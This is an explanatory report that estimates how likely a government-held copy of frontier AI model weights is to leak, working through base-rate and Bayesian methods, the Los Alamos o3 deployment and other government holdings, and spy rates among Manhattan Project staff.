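# Estimating the chance that a government-held copy of frontier model weights would leak

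## What is being estimated and how a record of leaks becomes a probability

A frontier AI model is one at least as capable as the best models of its time. Its weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. Developers have mostly kept the weights of their best models on computers they control and sold access over the internet. Governments have now begun to hold or run some frontier models on their own classified machines, where a staff member or an intruder could copy the weights.

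Government-held copies of frontier model weights are too recent to have much of a track record. Estimates of how likely one is to leak therefore have to rely on earlier cases: lost atomic secrets, cleared staff who spied or leaked, stolen hacking tools, breached agency networks, and the few sets of model weights that have already leaked. Turning those cases into a probability requires some definitions and a little mathematics.

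### What a thief would have

Model weights are worth stealing mainly because training a frontier model costs far more than running one. In a 2024 study of how developers could protect their weights, the research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the finished weights avoids those costs, along with the data gathering and research behind the model, and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

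A leak is also permanent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that hosting sites can take down a published model, which stops many casual users, but that nobody can reach the copies people have already stored or posted elsewhere. They were describing weights that a developer publishes on purpose. They expect stolen weights to carry similar risks with fewer constraints, since a thief can remove the model's safeguards and has no reputation or customers to protect. An organisation can't invalidate stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, so they lose their value only as better models become available elsewhere.

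How exposed a model's weights are depends on who controls the machines that store them. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access levels, from closed models, which users reach through an app or programming interface and can perhaps adjust for their own needs, to open models, whose weights users can download. A ministry that buys access to a hosted model is near the closed end, even if its work is secret. The developer can send a fix to every user at once or end the service, and the ministry has no file for anyone to steal. A government-held copy is a full set of weights stored on machines that a government body controls. The agency is then in roughly the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model, although the model remains closed to everyone else. The weights could now leak from at least one more place, which the developer's own security does not cover.

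Most people in the agency who use the model never need the weights file. RAND notes that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the full set, so these users can work through an interface that resists copying. People with file access are those who could reach the weights file itself, such as system administrators. Analysts who type questions into the model do not have file access, and not every cleared person (someone a government has approved to see classified information) has it. An agency with 5,000 cleared staff might have 200 people with file access, so using one number in place of the other would change a rate per person by a factor of 25.

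### Four events that share a name

A leak, for the purpose of an estimate, is any event after which someone unauthorised has the complete weights, whether or not that person publishes them and whether or not anyone notices. Everyday use of the word is looser and runs together at least four things:

- Copying by an insider: a person with file access takes a copy out, for money, for a cause, for a new employer or for no clear reason.
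- Theft by a foreign state: an intelligence service gets the file, through an intrusion or a recruited employee, and keeps quiet about it.
- Publication: the weights appear where anybody can download them.
- Mishandling with no known recipient: a storage device goes missing, or someone puts the file on a machine where it does not belong, and nobody can establish whether an outsider obtained it.

These categories can overlap. If an administrator copies the file for a foreign service and the service later posts it online, a careless tally would include the same leak three times, as an insider case, a state theft and a publication. It is sensible to count each episode once, when the first unauthorised person has the whole file. Mishandling is hard to count under that rule because it is a leak only if somebody picked the file up. A record with many mishandling cases therefore supports both a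 low count that excludes them and a high count that includes them.

The chance that anyone finds out also varies a great deal. Publication reveals a leak, but a foreign intelligence service has strong reasons to hide a theft. The discovery lag (the time between a theft and its victim learning of it) may therefore run to years, and the discovered share (the fraction of all thefts in a period that are known today) may be well below one. This makes a count of known thefts a lower bound, which needs to be corrected for undiscovered thefts.

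Careful sources can seem to contradict each other if leaks and thefts are treated as the same thing. RAND counted models that had ended up in circulation against their developers' wishes, and wrote in 2024 that a model then among the most capable had irreversibly leaked at least once, and arguably twice. Bengio and colleagues counted thefts, so their report of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025 does not contradict RAND's count.

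### From a count to a probability

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to estimate its odds.
2. Count the events in it.
3. Count the exposure, the amount of opportunity for a leak, in person-years, site-years or agency-years. Holders that never lost anything belong in this total just as much as those that did.
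4. Divide events by exposure. The result is the base rate: how often the event happened per unit of exposure.
5. Multiply the base rate by the exposure of the copy in question and convert the product with P = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure), where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

In an invented record, ten agencies each held comparable secrets for ten years, and two leaks occurred. The exposure is 100 agency-years, so the base rate is 0.02 leaks per agency-year. If one agency holds a copy for five years, the expected number of leaks is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and the probability of at least one leak is P = 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent.

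The exponential converts an expected number of leaks into a probability. If the five years are divided into many short slices, the chance of getting through one slice without a leak is 1 minus the rate times the length of the slice, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−rate × exposure), and P is 1 minus that limit. The conversion barely changes small numbers (0.1 becomes 0.095) but changes larger ones a lot. If ten agencies each hold a copy for five years, the expected number of leaks is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* makes the same observation about laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where the risk at one facility in one year is probably low but grows much higher across many facilities and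 years.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, so that one leak makes another neither more nor less likely. Real leaks often cluster. A recruited spy may bring in a colleague, or a flaw in software that several agencies use may let one intruder into all of them. If both leaks in the invented record had come through the same contractor, the 100 agency-years would contain one independent incident, and the five-year chance would drop from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, though the losses from that incident would be worse. A leak can also make another less likely, when the agency responds by tightening its security.

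The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the rate can change when the staff grows, when security improves, or when foreign services want the weights more because models have become more useful. If we know how the rate changes, we can add it up year by year. For example, if it starts at 0.01 per year and doubles annually, the five-year total is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.31, and P is 27 percent. Using the first year's rate for all five years would give only 4.9 percent. An estimate that applies the record's rate unchanged will therefore be too low if the record comes from a period when leaks were less likely than they will be while the government holds the weights.

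This sum is easy to get wrong when the rate changes over time. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same formula to estimate how long a large conspiracy could last before one of its members exposed it. For a conspiracy whose members gradually die off, it multiplied the elapsed time by the current rate. In one example, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A *Correction* (2016), published some weeks later, replaced the product with the integral of the rate over time, which is the continuous version of the yearly sum above, and the corrected curves only rise.

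A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, explains that the model is also memoryless, meaning that if the same people are involved, the chance of exposure next year does not depend on how long the secret has already lasted. That is reasonable when the leak rate is known. When it isn't, as is usually the case, four years without a known leak are some evidence that the holder is careful, or at least that nobody is trying hard to obtain the weights.

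### Few events, or none

Two leaks are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.04 leaks per agency-year, 100 agency-years would still produce two or fewer leaks about 24 percent of the time. If it were 0.01, they would produce two or more about 26 percent of the time. The invented record is therefore not enough to distinguish reliably between these rates, though one is four times the other.

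Bayesian statistics handles this by starting from a prior, a spread of belief over possible rates, and updating it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when little is known beforehand, and for a rate it amounts to adding half an event to the count. After k events in exposure E, belief about the rate follows a gamma distribution with shape k + 1/2, rate parameter E and mean (k + 1/2)/E. Nuclear engineers routinely use this method. Idaho National Laboratory's *SPAR Initiating Event Data and Results*, a table of inputs for reactor risk models, lists 8 losses of a vital electrical supply in 965.8 years of reactor operation and gives the mean rate as 8.5/965.8, or 0.0088 per year.

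The chance of no leak in further exposure t, averaged over all the rates in that distribution, is (E/(E+t))^(k+1/2). For the invented record, with k = 2, E = 100 and t = 5, that is (100/105)^2.5, or 0.885, so the chance of at least one leak is 11.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent from the simple formula. The range around these figures is more useful than either one. The middle 90 percent of the distribution runs from about 0.006 to 0.055 leaks per agency-year, which gives a 3 to 24 percent chance of at least one leak over five years. That range reflects only chance variation in the number of leaks, and doesn't account for doubt about whether the ten agencies resemble the new holder at all.

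When no leaks have been recorded, dividing the count by E gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offers surgeons the rule that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval on its probability is 3/n. For leaks, the corresponding bound on the rate is about 3/E. At that rate, the chance of seeing no leaks would be only 5 percent, since setting exp(−rate × E) equal to 0.05 gives rate × E = 2.996.

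In another invented example, holders of comparable files have gone 60 site-years without a leak. The upper bound on the leak rate is 3/60, or 0.05 per site-year, so the chance of a leak from a copy kept at two sites for five years (10 site-years) could be as high as 39 percent. For the same record, the Jeffreys formula gives a (60/70)^(1/2) = 0.926 chance of no leak, or a 7.4 percent chance of a leak.

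The 39 percent is about five times the 7.4 percent because it uses the highest leak rate reasonably consistent with the clean record, while the 7.4 percent is an average over all the rates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing the two kinds of estimate. Comparing a rule-of-three bound for one option with an ordinary estimate for another sets a pessimistic number against a neutral one, and combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5 percent. But the 7.4 percent is sensitive to the choice of prior, because with k = 0 the half-event from the prior is the entire numerator.

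### Which record to use

The first and hardest step, before any of this arithmetic, is choosing which past cases to count. A government-held copy is a classified file, a piece of software that an intelligence service would like to have, an item on an agency network, something that people with security clearances look after, and a set of model weights. Each description fits a different set of past cases with a different leak rate, and no rule of probability determines which set to use.

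Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious when probability is defined as a frequency within some class, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other accounts of probability also face it. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecaster with thousands of predictions can check groups of them against outcomes. But one copy on one agency's machines will either leak or not, and neither result would show that 5 percent had been a better forecast than 20 percent.

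Forecasters face the same difficulty when they take the outside view, which means starting from how similar cases turned out before looking at the details of the one at hand. A narrower class of cases resembles the one at hand more closely but contains fewer events, perhaps none. Forecasters can try several classes and use what they know about causes to judge which similarities matter. If the resulting estimates are close together, the choice of class matters little, but if they are far apart, the range should be reported as part of the finding.

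Estimates based on the same accident data can differ widely, as a dispute over laboratory safety shows. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the recorded rate of accidental infections in high-containment laboratories by the chance that one infection would spread worldwide. They estimated that work on a novel transmissible flu virus carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments.

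Any agency guarding weights could argue as Fouchier did. No earlier holder had quite the same building, network or vetting, so the agency could treat itself as a unique case and reduce the historical leak rate for each of its precautions in turn. Some reduction may well be justified. But after a few of these reductions, the estimate depends mostly on their size and hardly at all on the historical record. It is then only as reliable as the evidence that each precaution works and that the precautions do not all fail together.

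### The standard example

To compare records, we need to apply them to the same case. The standard example is one copy that one agency holds at two sites for five years, with 200 people who have access to the files. Its exposure is 200 × 5 = 1,000 person-years, 2 × 5 = 10 site-years, or 1 × 5 = 5 agency-years, depending on the unit.

The five years are the holding period, or how long the agency keeps a copy that would still be worth stealing. That may be too long for a single set of weights. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent benchmarks, so a file could lose much of its appeal well before year five. Five years fits better if the agency keeps replacing its copy with a newer one. With a two-year holding period, the figures fall to 400 person-years, 4 site-years and 2 agency-years, and the 9.5 percent from the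 invented record becomes 3.9 percent.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of record. Give each of the ten invented agencies ten sites and 5,000 cleared staff, keep the same two leaks, and apply the record to the standard example in each unit:

| Unit | Exposure in the invented record | Leaks per unit | Exposure of the standard example | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency-years | 100 | 0.02 | 5 | 9.5% |
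| Site-years | 1,000 | 0.002 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Person-years | 500,000 | 0.000004 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The answers differ by a factor of more than twenty because the standard example has two sites and 200 people, while the agencies in the record had ten sites and 5,000 people. All three rows would agree for a holder the same size as those agencies.

Which row to use depends on how leaks happen. If the main danger is an individual taking the file, the risk should grow with the number of people who can reach it, so person-years are the natural unit. If the main danger is a break-in at a particular location, site-years fit better. If a foreign service targets the agency, or an intruder gets into a network that all its sites share, extra staff and buildings add little risk, and agency-years fit best. RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and to authorise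 fewer people to access them. An agency that followed this advice would reduce its person-years and perhaps its site-years, but not its agency-years.

Another problem with real records is that the events and the exposure may not cover the same set of facilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby had two sources for laboratory infections. One gave 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. The other, from the laboratories of a single US institute, gave 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 for every 100 full-time worker-years. That is about 5 percent a year for a laboratory with five full-time workers. Part of the gap arises because the first source counted infections only at the containment level under study but included laboratories at other levels in its laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby list this among the reasons their figures may understate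 the risk.

Grimes's leak rates for secrets have a similar flaw that is more relevant here. Grimes worked backwards from scandals that had come to light, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did. This gave about 4 leaks per million person-years for the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and 245 for faulty forensic work at the FBI. Over the standard example's 1,000 person-years, those rates give leak probabilities of 0.4 percent and 22 percent. Neither is a usable estimate for weights, because each rests on one event and Grimes looked only at secrets that did come out. Grimes treats both secrets as having lasted six years, so the sixty-fold difference between the rates comes entirely from the headcounts, which were 500 for the FBI's forensic staff and 30,000 for the NSA. The NSA figure is the agency's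 entire workforce. Grimes concedes that far fewer people would have known of the programme, and a count of 500 would have made the two rates identical.

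## The copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos and other government holdings

The agency in the standard example is invented, but at least one real holder resembles it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, lost secrets to spies during the Second World War. Since 2025, it has kept a copy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on its Venado supercomputer. This copy is the best-documented case of a government holding a frontier model, but several of the numbers needed to estimate its chance of leaking are not public.

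### From the agreement to the classified network

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado. It also planned to move the machine to a classified network shared with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. OpenAI left the choice of model open in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), promising "o1 or another o-series model", with help from Microsoft and safety advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

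An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Keating does not report what happened to the contents of the briefcases afterwards. If nobody wiped or destroyed them, they are a second copy.

Sources differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Keating puts the move in August 2025 and writes that scientists had used the system for a wide range of research before then. But on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, used the same words in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). "Earlier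 this year" would be an odd way to describe a move made within the past four weeks, though it doesn't rule out August.

The date of the move slightly affects the estimate. If Keating is right, the weights spent up to three months on a machine outside the classified network, but if the move came before May, they spent no time there. Keating also says the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so those months may not have been much riskier than the ones that followed.

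### Sites, years and people

Venado is in a single computing centre at Los Alamos. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model from their desktop computers, but no public account suggests that Livermore or Sandia stores the weights. It makes sense to count one site when estimating the risk that someone reaches the machine itself, and three when estimating the risk that an intruder enters the shared network from any of the laboratories. Whether a backup exists elsewhere is not public.

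Nobody has announced when Los Alamos will stop holding the o3 weights. According to Keating, a supercomputer there now lasts about three to five years, down from five or six. Venado dates from 2024, so it would retire between 2027 and 2029, and weights that arrived in May 2025 would stay for roughly two to four years. o3 has probably already lost much of its appeal to thieves, because downloadable models catch up quickly. But the laboratory planned to bring in two more machines designed for AI, Mission and Vision, in summer 2026, one of them for weapons research. If it loads newer models onto them, it will hold a series of copies, and the standard example's five years is about right.

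The number of people with file access is the largest gap. OpenAI wrote that the National Laboratories "host approximately 15,000 scientists", but this is not the number eligible to use o3, since Venado serves only three of the 17 laboratories, over a classified network. Los Alamos's total staff of about 18,000 is also a poor substitute, because the people who matter are Venado's administrators, whoever runs its storage and backups, and possibly some engineers from OpenAI or the companies that built the machine. There might be 20 such people if the machine is tightly run and 300 if it is loosely run, but both numbers are guesses.

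| Quantity | Public information | Guessed range for Venado | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites storing the file | At least 1 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Years held | Began May 2025, no end date | 2–4 | 5 |
| People with file access | None | 20–300 | 200 |
| Site-years | – | 2–12 | 10 |
| Person-years | – | 40–1,200 | 1,000 |
| Agency-years | – | 2–4 | 5 |

The standard example is near the top of the range for site-years and person-years and slightly above it for agency-years, so it describes a holding that is probably a bit larger and longer than Venado's. The person-years estimate is the least certain, with a thirtyfold range that comes mostly from uncertainty about the headcount. Counting 15,000 people for four years would give 60,000 person-years, 50 times the top of the range.

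Venado's history is too short to give a useful leak rate. May 2025 to December 2026 is about 1.6 agency-years. If nothing leaked in that time, the rule of three allows a rate as high as 3/1.6, or 1.9 leaks per year, at which a leak within five years would be all but certain. On the same assumption, the Jeffreys formula gives a (1.6/6.6)^(1/2) = 0.49 chance of no leak over five further years, or a 51 percent chance of a leak. That figure isn't a reliable forecast, because it reflects the prior far more than anything that happened at Los Alamos.

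### Copies on contractors' machines

Other government deployments are harder to classify, because a developer can lose control of a model without the government gaining control of the machines it runs on. Anthropic's Claude is the clearest example. US intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used a version called Claude Gov through platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners.

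A lawsuit revealed that Anthropic has little control over that version. The department had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it runs in a national security system. The company can't directly see how the department uses the model, and can enforce its limits on use only through a contract. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't read them.

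A different court later upheld a parallel designation. As Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". That fear is about how Anthropic builds the model and doesn't depend on access to the department's machines, so the two rulings are compatible on the question of access. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

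The physical location of the Claude weights is less clear. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform from the contractor Palantir, with cloud security up to the "secret" level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon partly to Amazon, whose cloud handles classified material under a partnership with the intelligence agencies that began in 2013. If a contractor runs the machines, the government does not strictly hold the copy, but Anthropic's own security doesn't protect it either.

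Los Alamos is more similar to this arrangement than it looks, since a private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the government. For an estimate, it makes sense to group contractor-run classified copies with government-held ones and to count the contractor's administrators among the people with file access. The contractor's machines also affect when the holding period ends. The department began removing Claude from its systems in 2026, but that ends the exposure only if somebody also deletes the weights from the contractor's machines.

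OpenAI's arrangement with the same department looks more like hosted access. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company deploys its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety systems, and keeps cleared staff involved. The terms exclude edge devices, meaning hardware in the field, and the department's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. But OpenAI did not specify whose data centres store the weights. A cloud for classified work might well belong to a contractor, in which case there could be another copy outside OpenAI's buildings even though OpenAI operates the service.

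An installation that sounds private can also be hosted on a company's servers. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes setting up the laboratory's "own instance of ChatGPT" for sensitive but unclassified questions. The instance runs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Sandia keeps the conversations private, but there is no reason to think that it has the weights.

### Whether the NSA ever had Mythos

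It is less clear whether the NSA held a copy of Mythos, a series of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop*, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using its successor, Mythos 5, and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide because it had no practical way to enforce a restriction by nationality. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

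The simplest explanation, and probably the correct one, is that Anthropic was hosting Mythos 5 and turned it off. Anthropic could not have done the same to Claude Gov. By 27 June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was working with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 again, as one would expect if it could turn the service on and off.

Two details fit less well. Defense One's sources said that some NSA analysts heard on a Friday, apparently 19 June, that they would lose the model. That was a week after the government's order, but anyone using the same service as other customers should have lost it when they did. Defense One also reports, at second hand, a US official's explanation that the NSA's red teams, who test the agency's own networks by attacking them, could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme.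 That explanation is about permission, and an agency can lose permission to use a file that it still has.

Losing access is therefore only moderate evidence that no copy exists. If the government ordered Los Alamos to stop using o3, the scientists would lose access, but the weights would remain on Venado and could still be stolen. According to one of Defense One's sources, the NSA may still have earlier versions of Mythos under prior arrangements. Those arrangements could involve hosted access or a copy. It is sensible to leave Mythos 5 out of a count of known copies without treating it as proven that the NSA holds no weights that could leak.

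The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, while US allies kept Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. That suggests the institute used a hosted model. There is no public evidence that Britain or any other country outside the United States has a copy of a frontier model, but governments may not announce such copies. The lockout may make them more likely. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that every nation would now be asking what it needed "to achieve sovereignty", and a copy on a country's own machines is one obvious answer.

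### Thirty days instead of five years

Governments also see some models before the public does. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Also in June 2026, the government was reportedly asking Meta to share its models for review (Moon 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*).

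Testers can do a lot through hosted access, and if they get only that, the framework creates no government-held copy. But suppose an agency with the standard example's two sites and 200 people receives the full weights for 30 days and then deletes them. The exposure is 30/365 = 0.082 agency-years, 0.16 site-years or 16 person-years, each about one sixty-first of the five-year figure. At the previous section's invented rate of 0.02 leaks per agency-year, the chance of a leak falls from 9.5 percent over five years to 0.16 percent over the 30 days.

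That comparison is too favourable to the short window. The rate may be higher before release, when the model is new and nobody outside has anything equivalent. Each delivery also carries some risk however long the copy stays, because somebody has to transport the weights, install them and later erase every trace. Call this fixed risk d, so that P = 1 − exp(−(d + rate × time)). If d is 0.005, another invented number, the chance of a leak is 0.66 percent for the 30-day copy and 10 percent for the five-year one. The five-year copy is then about 15 times as likely to leak, instead of about 60 times.

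Repeated testing can cancel even that advantage. If the agency tests twelve models a year, it has a copy on its machines for 360 days out of 365. Over five years, with no delivery risk, the chance that at least one of the 60 models leaks is 9.4 percent, almost the same as for a single copy held throughout. Including the delivery risk raises it to 33 percent. A long-term holder also faces the delivery risk each time it replaces its copy, but with one replacement a year there would be only five deliveries in that period, and the chance of a leak would be about 12 percent.

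## The Manhattan Project's secrets and its spies

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States. In 1942 Moscow told its intelligence officers in New York to make the bomb a leading priority. The device the Soviets tested in August 1949 was virtually identical in design to the one the project had tested four years earlier, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The history estimates that spying saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months.

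The Manhattan Project can help us estimate what share of the people who could give away a secret of this kind actually do. It can't show how often such secrets leak, because it is only one project, and people study it partly because its secret got out.

### The known sources

Four of the known spies worked at Los Alamos, where the project designed and assembled the bombs. Klehr and Haynes identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019) by matching an FBI informant's reports with notes from KGB files. *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (Nuclear Museum) describes three more sources elsewhere in the project: George Koval, Russell McNutt and Clarence Hiskey.

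| Source | Work and access | Began passing secrets | Identified by the authorities | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist at Los Alamos; earlier worked on uranium enrichment in New York | Late 1941 (British work), February 1944 (US work) | January 1950 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on the plutonium bomb, Los Alamos | October or November 1944 | Early 1950s | 1995 |
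| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos; made models of the bomb's explosive lenses | Late 1944 | June 1950 | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos; worked on the detonators' firing circuit | By 1945 | 1955 | 2019 |
| George Koval | Army technician; radiation safety at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | During the war, date uncertain | Years later | 2007 |
| Russell McNutt | Contractor's engineer; helped design an enrichment plant | 1944 | Unclear | 2009 |
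| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist at Columbia and Chicago | By 1943 | 1944 | Late 1940s |

Of these seven, the authorities caught only Hiskey during the war. FBI agents saw him meet a Soviet military intelligence officer, and the Army called up his reserve commission and sent him to rural Canada. The FBI also overheard Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, offering to help the Soviets and handing over some notes. He lost his place on the project before he could become a regular source, so he is not in the table.

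Two physicists on the allied project in Canada, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, spied as well. In February 1945, May handed over what he knew, including what he had learned on visits to the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. A Soviet code clerk's defection exposed him later that year. Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. If a count of spies includes these two, the workforce it is compared with should include their colleagues in Canada.

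The true number is probably higher than seven. OSTI lists several sources nobody has positively identified, though two of them may be people already known. QUANTUM, who supplied information on gaseous diffusion (a method of enriching uranium) in the summer of 1943, resembles Boris Podolsky, a physicist outside the project who gave the Soviet embassy a memorandum on the subject that year. FOGEL, who turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons, resembles McNutt, who refused to move his family to Oak Ridge. That leaves a physicist codenamed MAR and a stranger who dropped off a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that very little has come out about the operations of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, so there may be others.

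The project's officials thought they had stopped the spying. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 internal history that credited "prompt action" with preventing the loss of any substantial amount of information. But by the end of that year, Fuchs, Hall and McNutt were all active sources. Officials counted over 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage (FAS, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014). Few of those leaks can have revealed the bomb's design, so the number of leaks shouldn't be used as a count of spies.

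### Out of how many people?

The usual figure for the project's workforce, about 125,000, is its peak. Turnover was high, so many more people worked on it in total. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, assumes that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workers each month and estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Most were in construction or plant operations. The vast majority did not know what the project was for, as the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* notes, so they could not have given away the design.

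Los Alamos was much smaller. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) gives its population as 5,675 at the end of 1944, including families. A rough estimate of its technical workforce is 3,800, which combines the 1,823 soldiers in its Special Engineer Detachment by October 1945 with about 2,000 civilians, Wellerstein's upper figure for contractor staff there.

Even at Los Alamos, most workers saw only part of the design. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes "staff members", people with scientific degrees or equivalent training, who had unrestricted access to classified information. They could attend a weekly colloquium that gave regular attendees a generally complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Everyone else received only the information their tasks required. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) concludes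 that Seborer was almost certainly not a staff member and describes Greenglass's access as comparably limited. That leaves Fuchs and Hall as the spies who were staff members. The table below uses a guess of 400 to 1,000 for the number of staff members.

| Group | People | Known spies | Share | Chance of at least one spy among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed by August 1945 | 485,000 | 7 | 0.0014% | 0.3% |
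| Los Alamos residents, end of 1944 | 5,675 | 4 | 0.07% | 13% |
| Los Alamos technical workforce | About 3,800 | 4 | 0.11% | 19% |
| Los Alamos staff members | 400–1,000 (guess) | 2 | 0.2–0.5% | 33–63% |

The bottom row is the closest match for people with file access, who can reach everything a thief wants, but it is also the least certain. Even if the staff numbered exactly 1,000, two spies are so few that the Jeffreys method gives a 90 percent range of about 0.06 to 0.55 percent for the rate of spies. Among 200 people, that means an 11 to 67 percent chance of at least one spy.

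Narrowing the group further, to the British Mission at Los Alamos, would make the estimate worse, because nobody would single out that group without already knowing about Fuchs. He was one of its about 20 resident members, or 5 percent. At that rate, a group of 200 people would almost certainly include a spy.

### The 0.5 percent assumption

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that roughly 0.5 percent of key employees at the leading US AI company are compromised at the start of the forecast, rising to 1 percent in 2026. "Compromised" means actively leaking sensitive information to the other side, as a spy or under coercion. Dean calls the 0.5 percent roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's "top 1000 most important employees", which implies about five spies.

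If each of the standard example's 200 people with file access independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent. Dean, drawing partly on an anonymous poll of security professionals, similarly thinks that a future group of 200 heavily scrutinised employees would likely include at least one spy or coerced person.

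Fuchs and Hall clearly belong in the top 1,000, and Hiskey and McNutt plausibly do, but a fifth known spy is hard to find. The remaining candidates are Koval, who worked on radiation safety; Seborer, who arrived at Los Alamos as a private and laboratory assistant; and Greenglass, a machinist whom Carr describes as "semi-skilled". The fifth could also be an unidentified source. Counting only the named spies gives a rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent, which implies a 33 to 55 percent chance for the standard example. Dean's figure is somewhat high but reasonable, since some spies may never have come to light.

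Timing lowers the share a little, because Dean's percentage covers people compromised at the same moment, and Hiskey had left the project before Hall approached the Soviets. By late 1944 the top 1,000 plausibly included three active sources, Fuchs, Hall and McNutt, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, a group of 200 would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one source.

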